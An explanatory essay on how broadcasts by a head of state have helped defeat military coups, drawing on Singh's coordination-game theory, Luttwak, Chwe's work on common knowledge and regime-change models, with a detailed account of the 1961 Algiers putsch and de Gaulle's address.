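# Rival broadcasts by the recognized authority in failed military coups

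## Why both sides in a coup try to reach the army and the public first

A military coup is an attempt by people inside a state, usually soldiers, to remove those who govern it. Coups often unfold within hours, and most officers outside the plot do not know at the time how far it has spread. The plotters announce that they are in control, and sometimes a head of state who is still free publicly contradicts them. This is a *rival broadcast*, a public message in which the authority that soldiers already recognized disputes the plotters' claim.

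Three coup attempts, for example, failed after such a message. In April 1961, President Charles de Gaulle of France spoke on radio and television against four generals who had seized Algiers. In February 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform to oppose officers who were holding the parliament captive. In July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey spoke to the country by video call on a private news channel while soldiers were trying to overthrow him.

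A coup that fails after a speech may have failed for other reasons. Knowing what plotters lack helps explain how a speech could affect the outcome.

### A small force and a large army

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state elite try, illegally and openly, to unseat the chief executive. The threat of force is enough, even if nobody dies. A revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor rations was therefore a mutiny, since nobody challenged the prime minister. A Thai general who advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 was applying legal pressure, so that doesn't count either. Powell and Thyne also exclude revolutions, foreign invasions, and self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. They leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent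 them to justify repression. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Civilians can start a coup but seldom succeed without the military's help. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted one in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

Soldiers who start a coup have a similar problem. In *Coup d'État*, a handbook written from the plotters' point of view and first published in 1968, the strategist Edward Luttwak (2016) defines a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to take control of the rest from the government. That part can be very small. In Ghana in April 1967, three junior officers moved on the capital with a warrant officer and 119 soldiers, according to Ghana-Net's *Broadcasting House Accra*. One of the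 officers, a lieutenant, got as far as announcing over the radio that he had taken over the administration of the country, which EAUMF's *April 17, 1967* also records.

A coup force of a hundred or so men cannot fight an army, so it needs the army to stay where it is. Some units will stay put because they cannot assemble in time, and others because their commanders are waiting to see which side will win. Luttwak calls these undecided commanders the "wait and see" element and thinks their waiting usually helps the plotters. His handbook's plan is to block the roads into the capital just long enough for the bureaucracy and most of the army to accept the new government. Luttwak writes that troops loyal to the old government who arrive after that will be "the isolated band of rebels".

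Delay ruins this plan. Luttwak warns that if most of the army is neutral, even one loyal formation could defeat the coup, and any resistance encourages more. So both sides want to win over the undecided commanders early.

### Battle, election or coordination game

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh distinguishes three accounts of what decides a coup. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach's review of the book, summarizes them.

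Singh argues that the two sides in a coup hold back because they belong to the same country and hope to rule it without ruining it. They tend to surrender or flee when they start losing. Singh therefore objects to the view, which he associates with Luttwak, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger and more competent side. This association is a little unfair to Luttwak, who describes guns in a coup as "an aid to persuasion" and thinks that coups rarely succeed if the guns see much use.

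Others treat a coup as a violent election, in which the more popular side wins. Orbach recalls a historian who called the July 1944 plot against Hitler the last ballot in Nazi Germany, with only the generals voting. Singh doubts this view too, based on interviews with Ghanaian officers who had been on either side of several coups. Most said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They were concerned for their own safety and for their soldiers, and both concerns gave them reason to back the likely winner.

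Singh describes a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what that person expects the others to choose. Good Authority quotes Singh as saying that everyone "has an incentive to do what others are doing". An officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them if he expects the rest of the army to do so. In an interview that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says officers act this way because they want above all to avoid a civil war. This would also explain why coups are rarely bloody. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, highlights Singh's finding that officers will not sacrifice their subordinates for a lost cause.

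A leader's speech serves a different purpose under each account of coups. If a coup is like a battle, the speech mainly serves to get loyal units moving. If it is like an election, the speech has to persuade officers that the government deserves to survive. If it is a coordination game, the speech can sway an officer who has no orders and little attachment to the government, if it convinces him that other officers will now refuse to join the coup.

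### "Making a fact"

In this coordination game, plotters try to make a coup succeed by convincing soldiers that it already has, which Singh calls *making a fact*. Mitchell Sutton (2016), in a review of the book also titled *Seizing Power*, explains that plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined them. The officers then join the side they think is winning, which makes the bluff true. Plotters therefore should not ask for help but should say, in Singh's words as quoted by the Kellogg Institute, "We've already won".

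Ghana offers a neat example from the year before the lieutenants' attempt. The account in Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events* appears to come from the losing side, which may colour it. Plotters against President Kwame Nkrumah sent 124 men to take the radio station, and only eight got through. At six in the morning one of the leaders, Emmanuel Kotoka, went on the air to say that the army and police had taken over the government. An hour later resistance was still growing. The announcement was false when Kotoka made it, and it became true: Nkrumah, who was in Peking, never returned to Ghana. (Kotoka died in the attempt of April 1967.)

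The bluff is meant for officers, so its wording matters. Singh told GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that the first broadcast of a coup is for the military, not really for the people of the country. A long speech about the government's wrongs wastes the opportunity. Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had widespread support, and Singh blames its failure on a garbled message. It also helps to have a visible leader. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers’ Handbook*, Singh points out that a general who puts his name to a coup is taking a large personal risk, so listeners will assume he expects to win.

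A broadcast is better than telephoning commanders one at a time because they all hear it at once and each knows that the others have heard it too. Singh doubts that social media, at least as they stood in 2019, can do the same, because a viral tweet might reach 2 percent of a population over five days, and an officer who reads it doesn't know who else in the army has read it.

The government also needs to speak quickly, because an officer who hears the plotters' announcement and then nothing from the government has some reason to believe the announcement. Singh thought President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela looked weak in 2019 because he waited 12 hours to appear on television after the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called on the military to rise up.

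### What the reviewers dispute

Singh's reviewers mostly admire the coordination account, and they mostly think that it claims too much.

Rabinowitz points to coups that failed even though the plotters held the national broadcaster, including the 2016 attempt in Turkey. These cases count against the simple rule that whoever takes the station wins. They are weaker evidence against the idea of a coordination game, because soldiers can hold a station and still fail to convince anyone. The Ghanaian attempt of 1967 is harder to reconcile with that idea. Singh thinks it nearly succeeded because the broadcast left senior officers unsure who was in charge. But it collapsed when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, and Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging. She also suspects that legitimacy comes first, because whether plotters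 can reach a microphone and whether anyone believes them may depend on what soldiers already thought of the regime.

Sutton questions whether officers on both sides care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs, as Singh's theory requires. This seems to have been true in Ghana but need not be true everywhere. Sutton also doubts that one of Singh's main statistical findings, the higher success rate of high-ranking plotters, supports the theory. Singh takes it as a sign that generals bluff more credibly, but they may simply have more troops.

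Orbach first criticizes Singh's sample. The data cover 1950 to 2000, and of the eight attempts that Singh's book studies closely, seven are Ghanaian and one is Soviet. Orbach has studied two earlier coups, and belief mattered a good deal in both. In July 1944, the German plotters and their opponents agreed that the soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived. Once the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced by radio that Hitler was alive, even supporters of the plot began to desert, although the plotters claimed to have the whole army behind them.

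In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers killed several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. Some generals sympathized, and undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the army did not. After that, no one with influence could back the rebels, and the revolt collapsed within days.

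Orbach rightly takes these cases as evidence that ideology matters, but they don't refute the coordination account, which Orbach accepts as broadly valid. A German officer in 1944 had reason enough to abandon the plot if he thought that his own men or other officers' men were Nazis, even if he wasn't one himself. Soldiers' beliefs are one of the things an officer can use to predict what the rest of the army will do.

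### What makes an authority "recognized"

Hitler and Hirohito were each the *recognized authority*, the person or body that soldiers and officials regarded as entitled to command them before the coup attempt began. No plotter could gain that position by announcing that he held it.

Soldiers and the public may obey someone because of legal office, military rank, personal standing or simple habit. Luttwak thinks that plotters who seized power in Britain would not keep it for long, because the public and the civil service understand the legal basis of government and would act to restore it, even on behalf of ministers they disliked. The young officers in Tokyo had begun with assassinations, yet they became timid, almost paralysed, whenever they met a senior officer. Luttwak also warns that a young soldier who goes to arrest a well-known politician may end up taking orders from him.

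In most countries at most times, the same people have both legal authority and the loyalty of the troops, but a coup can separate the two. General Maurice Challe, one of the four leaders of the 1961 coup attempt in Algiers, had no legal authority left once it collapsed. However, the sergeants of the French army in Algeria had looked on him as their chief. According to Luttwak, the government did not dare give him a military escort to France, so it used riot police, who had never served under him.

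Luttwak therefore advises plotters to arrest the ministers who control the army and the police, along with any leader who is personally popular. He says they can leave ceremonial figures alone, and should try to use a well-liked head of state as a symbol of continuity if they can manipulate that person safely. The Tokyo rebels claimed to be rescuing the emperor from treacherous advisers, and they had no answer when he took the advisers' side. Hirohito told his generals this but made no broadcast. A recognized authority who can reach the right commanders privately may not need the radio.

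### Is the radio station still worth seizing?

In the preface to the 2016 edition, Luttwak writes that plotters can no longer expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", because even very small countries may now have a dozen and broadcasting matters less as people turn to social media. Yet in the fourth chapter he still calls control of the mass media coming from the political centre "our most important weapon" for establishing authority after a coup. His example is the king of Greece, who tried to overthrow the ruling junta in late 1967. The king broadcast from a weak provincial transmitter on an unusual wavelength, and his messages reached only a fraction of the population and sounded like an appeal for help.

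Luttwak does not reconcile the two passages, but they fit together fairly well. A captured station gives plotters a voice, preferably the one that listeners associate with the government, and it used to deny that voice to everyone else. Luttwak's handbook therefore advises plotters to hold the most authoritative station and sabotage the others, ideally with the help of a technician on the inside. Aаptured station is still worth having, but silencing everyone else has become very hard, and it was never easy. In July 1918 rebels against the Bolsheviks took the Moscow telegraph office and cabled all over Russia for support, but neglected the telephone office, and Lenin used the telephone to call up the troops who crushed them.

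Orbach thinks that monopolizing information is now nearly impossible in a modern country, and that Singh's emphasis on the single broadcast is therefore a little dated. Singh partly agrees, noting that satellite and cable have complicated the plotters' job. Plotters today have to convince undecided commanders who may also hear from the president within the hour.

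## How a second public message changes what officers expect of one another

An undecided commander who hears the plotters on the radio at six and the president at seven has to guess what the other commanders will do. His guess depends on what they have heard and on what he thinks each of them believes about the others.

### Common knowledge

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The political scientist Michael Chwe gives an example in *Rational Ritual* (2001). Two colleagues, say Ann and Ben, are separated by the crowd on a bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If Ben can't tell whether Ann heard the shout, he stays on. If he sees her look up but doubts that she saw him, he still stays on, because she may stay on in case he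 missed the shout. If their eyes meet, they both get off.

Nobody thinks through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) notes that real groups never reach the ideal of common knowledge and instead use rules of thumb, such as gathering everyone to declare their willingness face to face. Similarly, an officer doesn't need a long chain of reasoning if he knows that every barracks had the radio on.

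A *public signal* is information that all members of a group receive and know the others have received. Sending the same news to each member privately has a different effect. Before the 1996 Republican primary, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand voters in Iowa to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they matched the campaign's television advertisements. Chwe thinks this defense overlooks what voters knew about one another. A voter who got a call had little idea who else had got one, but people who see a television advertisement know that others are seeing it too, even if it reaches fewer people than the calls did.

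Governments seem to understand the difference between what many people know and what they know others know too. In Egypt, President Anwar Sadat's attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977 led to major riots. Since then, according to Chwe, the government has tried gradually shrinking the loaves and quietly replacing some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each buyer could notice these changes without knowing how many others had.

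There is also some experimental evidence, which Chwe describes in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015). Eric Arias took an audio soap opera against domestic violence to a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico. It affected people's attitudes when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, but had no significant effect when they heard it at home on a CD player. The setting was very different from a coup, and a meeting may sway people in other ways, but the programme was the same in each case.

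Chwe also regards obedience to an authority as a coordination game. He cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that if each man in a group believes all the others will obey someone who claims to be their superior, then all of them will obey him. A general who announces a takeover makes this claim, and a president who goes on the air an hour later disputes it before the same audience. Naunihal Singh's theory of coups draws a good deal on Chwe's work, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

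### Ten commanders

Suppose ten commanders must each decide whether to carry out the plotters' orders, and the coup wins if at least six comply. A commander who complies gains 1 if the coup wins and loses 1 if it fails. If he stays out, he gets 0 either way. So he should comply if he thinks the coup has a better than even chance of winning with his help.

With his help, the coup succeeds if at least five of the other nine commanders comply. Suppose he expects each of them to comply independently with probability p. The coup's chance of success is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k commanders out of nine.

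| Probability that each other commander complies | Coup's chance if he complies too | His expected gain from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.96 |
| 0.55 | 0.62 | +0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.27 | −0.47 |

A commander who has heard only the plotters might put p at 0.8 and comply. If a message from the president lowers p to 0.4, he stays out. If it lowers p only to 0.6, he still complies, because the coup's chance of success is still 0.73. When p is near the middle of its range, though, a small change is enough to reverse his decision.

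The game has two stable outcomes, and each confirms the expectation that produced it. If every commander expects the rest to comply, all ten comply and the coup wins. If every commander expects the rest to stay out, nobody complies, because anyone who did would be alone on the losing side. Expectations in between tend to move toward one of these two. A commander who puts p at 0.4 stays out, and if he supposes that the others have made the same calculation, he should expect them to stay out as well.

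The other nine commanders' choices are unlikely to be independent, because all the commanders have heard the same broadcasts. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the plotters' announcement has convinced all nine and a 0.2 probability that it has convinced none. Each commander is as likely to comply as before, but the coup's chance of success is 0.80, lower than the 0.98 calculated by assuming independence.

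A public message can also lower everyone's expectations of the coup's success together, which is hard to do privately. Suppose the president telephones three of the nine other commanders and wins them over. An undecided commander who doesn't hear about this still puts the coup's chance at 0.98. If he does hear, he lowers it to 0.66, since the coup now needs five of the remaining six, but he still complies. His estimate would fall to 0.33 only if the president won over a fourth commander and he knew about all four. The president might manage this by telephone in an evening, but a broadcast can reach all ten commanders at once, and each of them knows that it can reach the others.

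Giving officers who stay out a payoff of 0 is a convenient assumption. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) makes the same assumption in a related model. If staying out meant joining the government's side and sharing its fate, the tipping value of p would rise from 0.5 to about 0.55.

A more serious worry is that some coups can succeed even if the six commanders do nothing. The plotters Luttwak describes want most of the army to stay inactive, so a commander who waits is nearly as useful to them as one who complies. To stop a coup of that kind, the president needs someone to move against the plotters, and making officers hesitate isn't enough.

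### What the leader can change

Plotters want soldiers to believe that the head of state is dead, has been captured or has fled, and a live appearance disproves it. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, which uses data on coups from 1950 to 2017, finds that coups are more likely to succeed if the plotters capture the leader. Strong plotters are presumably better at capturing leaders, so capture may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

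A president's appearance on television is also evidence that control is contested, even if nobody believes the speech, because plotters in full control would have kept him off the air. In Venezuela in 1992, President Carlos Andrés Pérez addressed the country on television during Hugo Chávez's coup attempt. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, credit the address with reversing the coup, while Singh blames the coup's failure on Chávez's garbled message. Both could be right, since soldiers who have heard a muddled announcement are probably more willing to believe the president.

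A leader can also order troops to stay in their barracks. An officer who obeys can tell whichever side wins that he was following orders. If that excuse is worth 0.3 to a commander in the example, he will comply with the plotters only if the coup's chance of success is above 0.65. Because the order is public, he also knows that the other nine commanders have the same excuse. The order helps the leader against plotters who need active support, but it could backfire against Luttwak's plotters, who also want the troops in barracks.

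A threat of punishment harms a commander who joins a coup only if the coup fails. Suppose he would lose three times as much from defeat as he would gain from victory. He would then comply with the plotters only if he thought the coup's chance of success was above 0.75. If he put that chance at 0.98, the punishment would have to be about fifty times the gain to deter him. So a threat from a leader who seems finished has almost no effect, but it becomes more effective as officers begin to doubt the plotters.

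The government's message can succeed by making officers unsure who will win, even if it makes none of them more loyal. In the example, doubt has a much larger effect than loyalty. Suppose that betraying the government would trouble the commander's conscience by 0.5, half as much as defeat would hurt him, whichever side won. He would then comply with the coup only if he put its chance of success above 0.75, so at 0.98 he would still comply. A speech that stirred real loyalty could therefore fail if everyone still thought that the coup had won.

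Chwe likewise argues that, in coordination problems in general, people can move from one outcome to another without any change in what they want. In a free-rider problem, somebody has to change people's incentives because each person would rather let others do the work.

Doubt may keep commanders from joining a coup, but someone still has to arrest the plotters, and in Ghana in 1967 that required officers loyal to the government. A commander who is not loyal himself may also hesitate if he expects the others to be loyal, as with the German officers of 1944.

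Some of these expectations come from earlier coups. In Little (2017), *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers want to join a coup only if others join, and they all know that a regime that has survived past attempts is relatively strong. They may therefore not rebel against such a regime, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects that nobody else will. If Little is right, a president who has already defeated one coup should find it easier to make officers doubt the next one.

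### Games with slightly different private information

The example of the ten commanders does not determine which of the two stable outcomes will occur. In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced *global games*, which are coordination games in which each player has slightly different private information. These small differences in information often leave only one stable outcome.

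*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) sets out a standard version, in which citizens decide whether to rise against a regime of strength θ. The regime falls if the share who rise is greater than θ. If θ is below 0, it falls even if nobody rises. If θ is 1 or more, it survives even if everybody does. In between, the regime is fragile, and either outcome is possible if its strength is common knowledge.

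Suppose each citizen has a private estimate of θ, which may be a little too high or too low. Citizens with very low estimates will rise whatever the others do. Citizens with slightly higher estimates realize this and rise too, which encourages those just above them. The same reasoning runs downwards from citizens who think the regime can't lose, and the two chains meet at a single threshold.

Suppose citizens will rise only if the probability of success is at least c. A citizen whose estimate of the regime's strength leaves him undecided therefore puts the probability of collapse at c. When the regime's strength is exactly at the threshold below which it falls, a share 1 − c of citizens have lower estimates than his, because errors in either direction are equally likely, and all of them rise. The regime falls if this share is greater than its strength, so the threshold is 1 − c. If citizens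 want a 75 percent chance of success before they act, only regimes with a strength below 0.25 will fall.

A precise public signal can undo this result by giving everyone something to coordinate on, so both outcomes may become possible again. Malis and Smith (2019), in *A global game of diplomacy*, found an exception in state visits. A foreign leader who has good private information, and who will be worse off if the regime falls, decides whether to visit. If that information is precise enough, there is again only one possible outcome, because citizens follow the visitor's lead. The visit has to be public to have this effect. They mention that the United States covertly supported the Somoza regime in Nicaragua until it fell in 1979 but ended top-level visits after 1973.

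In a coup, a general who appears on television beside the president is in something like the position of a visiting foreign leader, since he will suffer if the president loses. The president's own assurances count for less, because a president would give them in any case. Malis and Smith also describe a selection effect, in which foreign leaders prefer to visit rulers who are already secure. Generals may likewise declare for a president who was going to win anyway, so the effect of such gestures is hard to judge afterwards.

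Crowds can also be a public signal to officers. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a model in which protests help elites coordinate a coup, and the elites "overreact" to a protest because it is public. Officers might similarly overreact to a crowd that turns out for the president, which would help the government.

### More information or more reliable information

The plotters' announcement is often a bluff, and Edmond's model helps explain why a bluff can work on people who know they may be hearing one. In the model, the regime secretly pressures media outlets to make it look stronger. Each outlet weighs reporting the truth against pleasing the regime. Citizens know about the pressure and allow for it as best they can.

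Citizens can't fully correct for a regime's exaggeration because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts, and citizens don't know how strong theirs is. They also can't pool what they know. A single decision-maker in their place, with very precise information, would see through the exaggeration and overthrow every fragile regime.

In Edmond's 2011 version, a larger quantity of information helps the regime survive. Citizens' estimates cluster more tightly around the inflated average, so a small exaggeration can keep many of them at home. As the quantity grows without limit, every regime that could survive does. More reliable information, from outlets less willing to please the regime, lowers its chances. A given percentage increase in reliability has twice as large an effect as the same percentage increase in quantity.

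In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, Edmond (2013) found that more precise individual signals can help a regime. But if the number of signals grows, and the cost of manipulating them grows too, the regime becomes easier to overthrow unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information, as when pressuring a hundred outlets costs little more than pressuring ten.

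Edmond's model of popular uprisings applies fairly naturally to coups. Plotters who hold the main station and exaggerate their support correspond to the regime, and officers who might resist them correspond to the citizens. If so, the plotters may benefit from repeating their announcement on ten captured stations, but a single station outside their control could hurt them a good deal.

Something similar happened in Peru, though not during a coup. According to Liberal Currents' *Forming an Opposition Media Bloc in the Network Era*, the government's bribery system in the 1990s included television stations. The system began to break down when an incriminating videotape reached the one station that had seemed too small to be worth bribing.

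In Edmond's main model, only the regime manipulates information. Lukyanov and Makhmudova add an opposition leader who manipulates it in the opposite direction. Each citizen's estimate is then the regime's true strength, plus the regime's propaganda, minus the opposition's, plus a random error. Neither side produces propaganda when the regime is very strong or very weak, because the outcome is already settled. When the regime is close to collapse, it stops producing propaganda but the opposition continues.

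This last result doesn't fit rival broadcasts well. A government may well be close to collapse during a coup, and that is when its leader most wants to speak. The result depends on assuming that a regime at its tipping point has nothing to gain by holding on, which is hardly true of a president who expects prison or a firing squad. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also assume that citizens take what they hear at face value. Officers who hear two contradictory claims can't take both at face value, and they can learn something from the contradiction itself.

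### Why a ruler might want a free press

If a station outside the plotters' control is useful during a coup, a ruler might want one beforehand. Boleslavsky and colleagues argue similarly that citizens who know a lot about their ruler may protest against a bad one, but may also protest to bring back a good one after a coup. The researchers contrast two Soviet cases. In 1964 the public learned of the coup against Nikita Khrushchev only after it was over. In 1991, partly free media allowed Mikhail Gorbachev's supporters to start mass protests on the evening of the coup against him.

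In their model, the ruler chooses how free the media will be, which is the probability that they report truthfully whether the ruler is good or bad. Otherwise they report nothing useful. An officer then decides whether to attempt a coup, and citizens decide whether to protest. As the differences between citizens' costs of protesting shrink towards zero, a coup fails if the cost is less than (1 − θ) times the gain a protester expects from restoring the ruler, where θ is the share of citizens a protest needs to succeed.

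For example, suppose that a protest needs 60 percent of citizens to succeed, that restoring a good ruler is worth 0.5 to each protester, and that the loss from protesting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If citizens are certain that the ruler is good, they reverse a coup with probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If they think he is as likely to be bad as good, the expected gain is zero and nobody protests. An officer who knows no more than they do then overthrows the ruler, because he can do so without risk.

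Completely free media would give this ruler an even chance of survival. The officer would remove him if he turned out to be bad. If he turned out to be good, a coup would carry a 20 percent risk of failure, which is enough to deter the officer if his present position is worth more than 80 percent of what a successful coup would bring. A ruler whom citizens already trust has less reason to risk freeing the media. But if the officer has inside knowledge, citizens will take the coup itself as a sign that the ruler was bad, so even a popular ruler may need freer media to protect him.

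The free press in this model protects a ruler by informing citizens about him before the coup. It could also protect him by carrying his message during the coup, but Boleslavsky and colleagues don't model this. They count France in 1961, Spain in 1981 and Turkey in 2016 among the coups that mass protests helped to reverse. Of the three, Spain fits a theory about mass protest least well, because the king spoke to his generals before he addressed the public.

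### Can social media do the same?

Singh's main doubt about social media is whether it can create common knowledge, since an officer can't tell who else has read a post. After the Turkish coup attempt, Singh told On the Media that Twitter is very good at spreading information, but "it spreads it privately". A telephone call or an AI system's answer to one user also spreads information privately.

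Soldiers may also have reasons to avoid a public message. In the interview in Marginal Revolution, Singh suggests that most Venezuelan soldiers would not have followed Juan Guaidó's Twitter account in 2019, because military intelligence could punish them for it. Their colleagues would know this and assume that few had read his appeal. Guaidó also made his announcement at five in the morning, and Singh asked in GZERO Media who would be reading Twitter at that hour.

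Public messages also failed to help Burkina Faso's government in January 2022. According to The Conversation's *Burkina Faso*, the government denied on Twitter that a coup was taking place. The next morning, the president's party issued a call to arms over social media, which people largely ignored. By then soldiers had seized the national television broadcaster. This fits Singh's argument, although the appeal came from the president's party rather than the president himself, and it may have failed simply because it came too late.

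Liberal Currents is more hopeful about social media. Many people watch live streams at the same time and can see one another's comments, so online media sometimes do create common knowledge. Its main example is South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. This was closer to a self-coup than a coup attempt. Within hours it was clear that soldiers would not fire on protesters or members of the National Assembly, and military leaders turned against Yoon's plan. But people followed these events through many kinds of media, so it is hard to say how much social media contributed. Liberal Currents also acknowledges that online media are unwieldy and don't reliably produce such results.

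Singh told On the Media that "the jury's still out" on social media. They become more useful in a coup as they resemble broadcasting more closely, by reaching many people quickly and letting each of them know that the others have been reached. A message can start on a telephone and reach most of its audience by television, as President Erdoğan's video call did in Turkey. Once a television channel relays such a message, officers can assume that their colleagues have seen it. In Burkina Faso, the national channel could no longer relay such a message by the Monday morning, because the soldiers controlled it.

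## Algiers, 1961: a radio address to conscripts over their officers' heads

By April 1961 France had spent more than six years fighting the National Liberation Front (FLN), which wanted independence for Algeria. It had about 500,000 soldiers there and very few at home. De Gaulle had returned to power in 1958 after a revolt by settlers and officers in Algiers, who expected him to keep Algeria French. Instead he moved towards granting it independence. In a referendum in January 1961, about 75 percent of voters approved self-determination, and on 11 April de Gaulle told a press conference that decolonization was French policy. The next day General Maurice Challe agreed to lead a coup.

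### Four retired generals and a radio station

Challe had commanded the French forces in Algeria, as Raoul Salan had before him. Edmond Jouhaud, who was born in Algeria, had been inspector general of the air force, and André Zeller had been the army's chief of staff. All four had retired, so none commanded troops. A hostile portrait of Challe from April 1961, in the collection of the Institut Tribune Socialiste (1961), describes him as already repeating the main arguments for French Algeria two years earlier.

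Challe joined the putsch only eight days before its planned date, according to *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch* (Mitsuishi, 2018), which relies largely on the histories of Alistair Horne and Alexander Werth to reconstruct the events. Only one of the army's area commanders in Algeria had offered to take part.

On the night of Friday 21 April, 1,000 to 1,200 men of the First Foreign Parachute Regiment drove 30 kilometres from their base into Algiers. General Fernand Gambiez, the commander-in-chief in Algeria, tried to block the column with his official car. The paratroopers pushed the car into a ditch and arrested him. They also arrested a visiting minister and Jean Morin, the government's chief representative in Algeria, and by three in the morning they held the main public buildings. At Ouled Fayet they shot dead Sergeant Pierre Brillant, who was defending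 a radio transmitter.

At seven on Saturday morning Zeller announced on Radio-Alger that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara. At that point one regiment had seized only Algiers, though several others put themselves under the generals' command during the day. Naunihal Singh would call the announcement "making a fact", which means claiming that a coup has succeeded so that other units will believe it and join.

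Challe went on the air himself at a quarter past seven that evening. He named the other three generals and said the army would keep its oath to hold Algeria, so that its dead would not have died for nothing. He asked whether his listeners wanted Algiers to become a Soviet base. He also accused the government in mainland France of blatant illegality and reserved the right to extend the operation there. By Singh's standard, this message was weaker than the morning's because Challe was arguing for the coup when he needed to report its success.

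Brazzoduro notes in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d'Algérie* that the generals separately offered conscripts shorter military service. The offer should have appealed to men who served 24 to 30 months or more, but it was hard to believe. Their service was so long because of the war, which the generals wanted to continue. The coup had also cut Algeria off from France, where discharged conscripts wanted to go.

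The plotters also needed to take Paris. About 1,800 lightly armed paratroopers were waiting in the forest of Orléans and another 400 near Rambouillet, ready to join up with tanks and occupy the presidential palace. The interior ministry found out and arrested their leader, General Jacques Faure. The paratroopers received no orders after that, and they dispersed when a detachment of gendarmes went into the woods and told them to. An anarchist editorial of the time, put online by La Presse anarchiste (2013), argued that simultaneous strikes on Paris and Algiers would certainly have succeeded if the government had known nothing.

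On Sunday, ministers still had doubts about the two French divisions in Germany and even about the riot police. They placed old Sherman tanks around the parliament, and some broke down. If Challe's paratroopers had landed near Paris that day, the government would have had little to stop them with.

### De Gaulle's address

De Gaulle spoke on television and radio at eight on Sunday evening, 37 hours after Zeller's announcement. The delay was about three times as long as Nicolás Maduro's in 2019 but seems to have hurt de Gaulle less, perhaps because the plotters never claimed to have captured him. On Saturday, his government had also ordered the army to resist the coup by all means, and Prime Minister Michel Debré had appeared on the evening news.

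The address lasted six minutes and seventeen seconds. De Gaulle, who was 70 and had long been a civilian, wore his uniform from the Second World War. It would have reminded older viewers of his radio appeals to the French from London in 1940. Most conscripts in Algeria were listening on the radio and couldn't see the uniform, so he had to win them over with his voice and his words.

De Gaulle made the coup sound small. He said it appeared to be the work of "a quartet of retired generals" but was really the work of a group of "partisan, ambitious and fanatical" officers. He granted them a quick and limited competence. He said "alas" three times over the harm they had done to the state, and added that their duty, their honour and their reason for existing was to serve and obey.

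Zeller had claimed to speak for the army, and de Gaulle replied that Zeller spoke for four retired generals and a clique. An undecided officer who believed this would expect fewer of his colleagues to join the coup. De Gaulle's description was also legally accurate, at least about the leaders. In its opinion of the same day, the Conseil constitutionnel (1961), France's constitutional council, described them as general officers without a command.

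De Gaulle had asked the council for this opinion on Saturday because he wanted to use article 16 of the constitution, which gives a president full powers in an emergency. In the speech he announced that he was invoking it and said he had consulted the council, the prime minister and the presidents of both chambers of parliament. This countered the generals' charge that the government was illegal and showed officers that the heads of the main state institutions were free and in touch with the president. De Gaulle kept article 16 in force for about five months, although the coup lasted less than a week.

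In the name of France, de Gaulle ordered the use of "all means" to bar the plotters' way and forbade "any Frenchman, and first of all any soldier" to carry out any of their orders. He also said that nobody could accept their command on the pretext of operational or administrative need, which removed the most likely excuse for an officer who wanted to go along quietly. He ended by asking the French to help him.

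Reporters from the state broadcaster then questioned people in the street. Most said the speech had convinced them, and one hoped that unity behind de Gaulle might prevent a civil war, according to INA's *Microtrottoir on the last speech of General de Gaulle on Algeria*. The broadcaster reported directly to the ministry of information, so the interviews are weak evidence of opinion in France, and they don't show what soldiers in Algeria thought.

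### An order that soldiers could obey by doing nothing

Most conscripts had no way of attacking a parachute regiment. Following the order about "all means" would have taken weapons, a plan and comrades who agreed with it, but a conscript could obey the prohibition by staying where he was. If a lorry didn't leave or a message didn't arrive, his colonel couldn't easily tell whether someone had refused an order, lost it or never received it.

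A soldier who disobeys his colonel normally commits an offence, but under de Gaulle's prohibition the offender was the colonel who passed on Challe's orders. The editorial in La Presse anarchiste called the speech decisive for conscripts in particular, because it made their spontaneous opposition to the coup legal. On this view, conscripts already disliked the coup, and de Gaulle made it safer for them to act on that.

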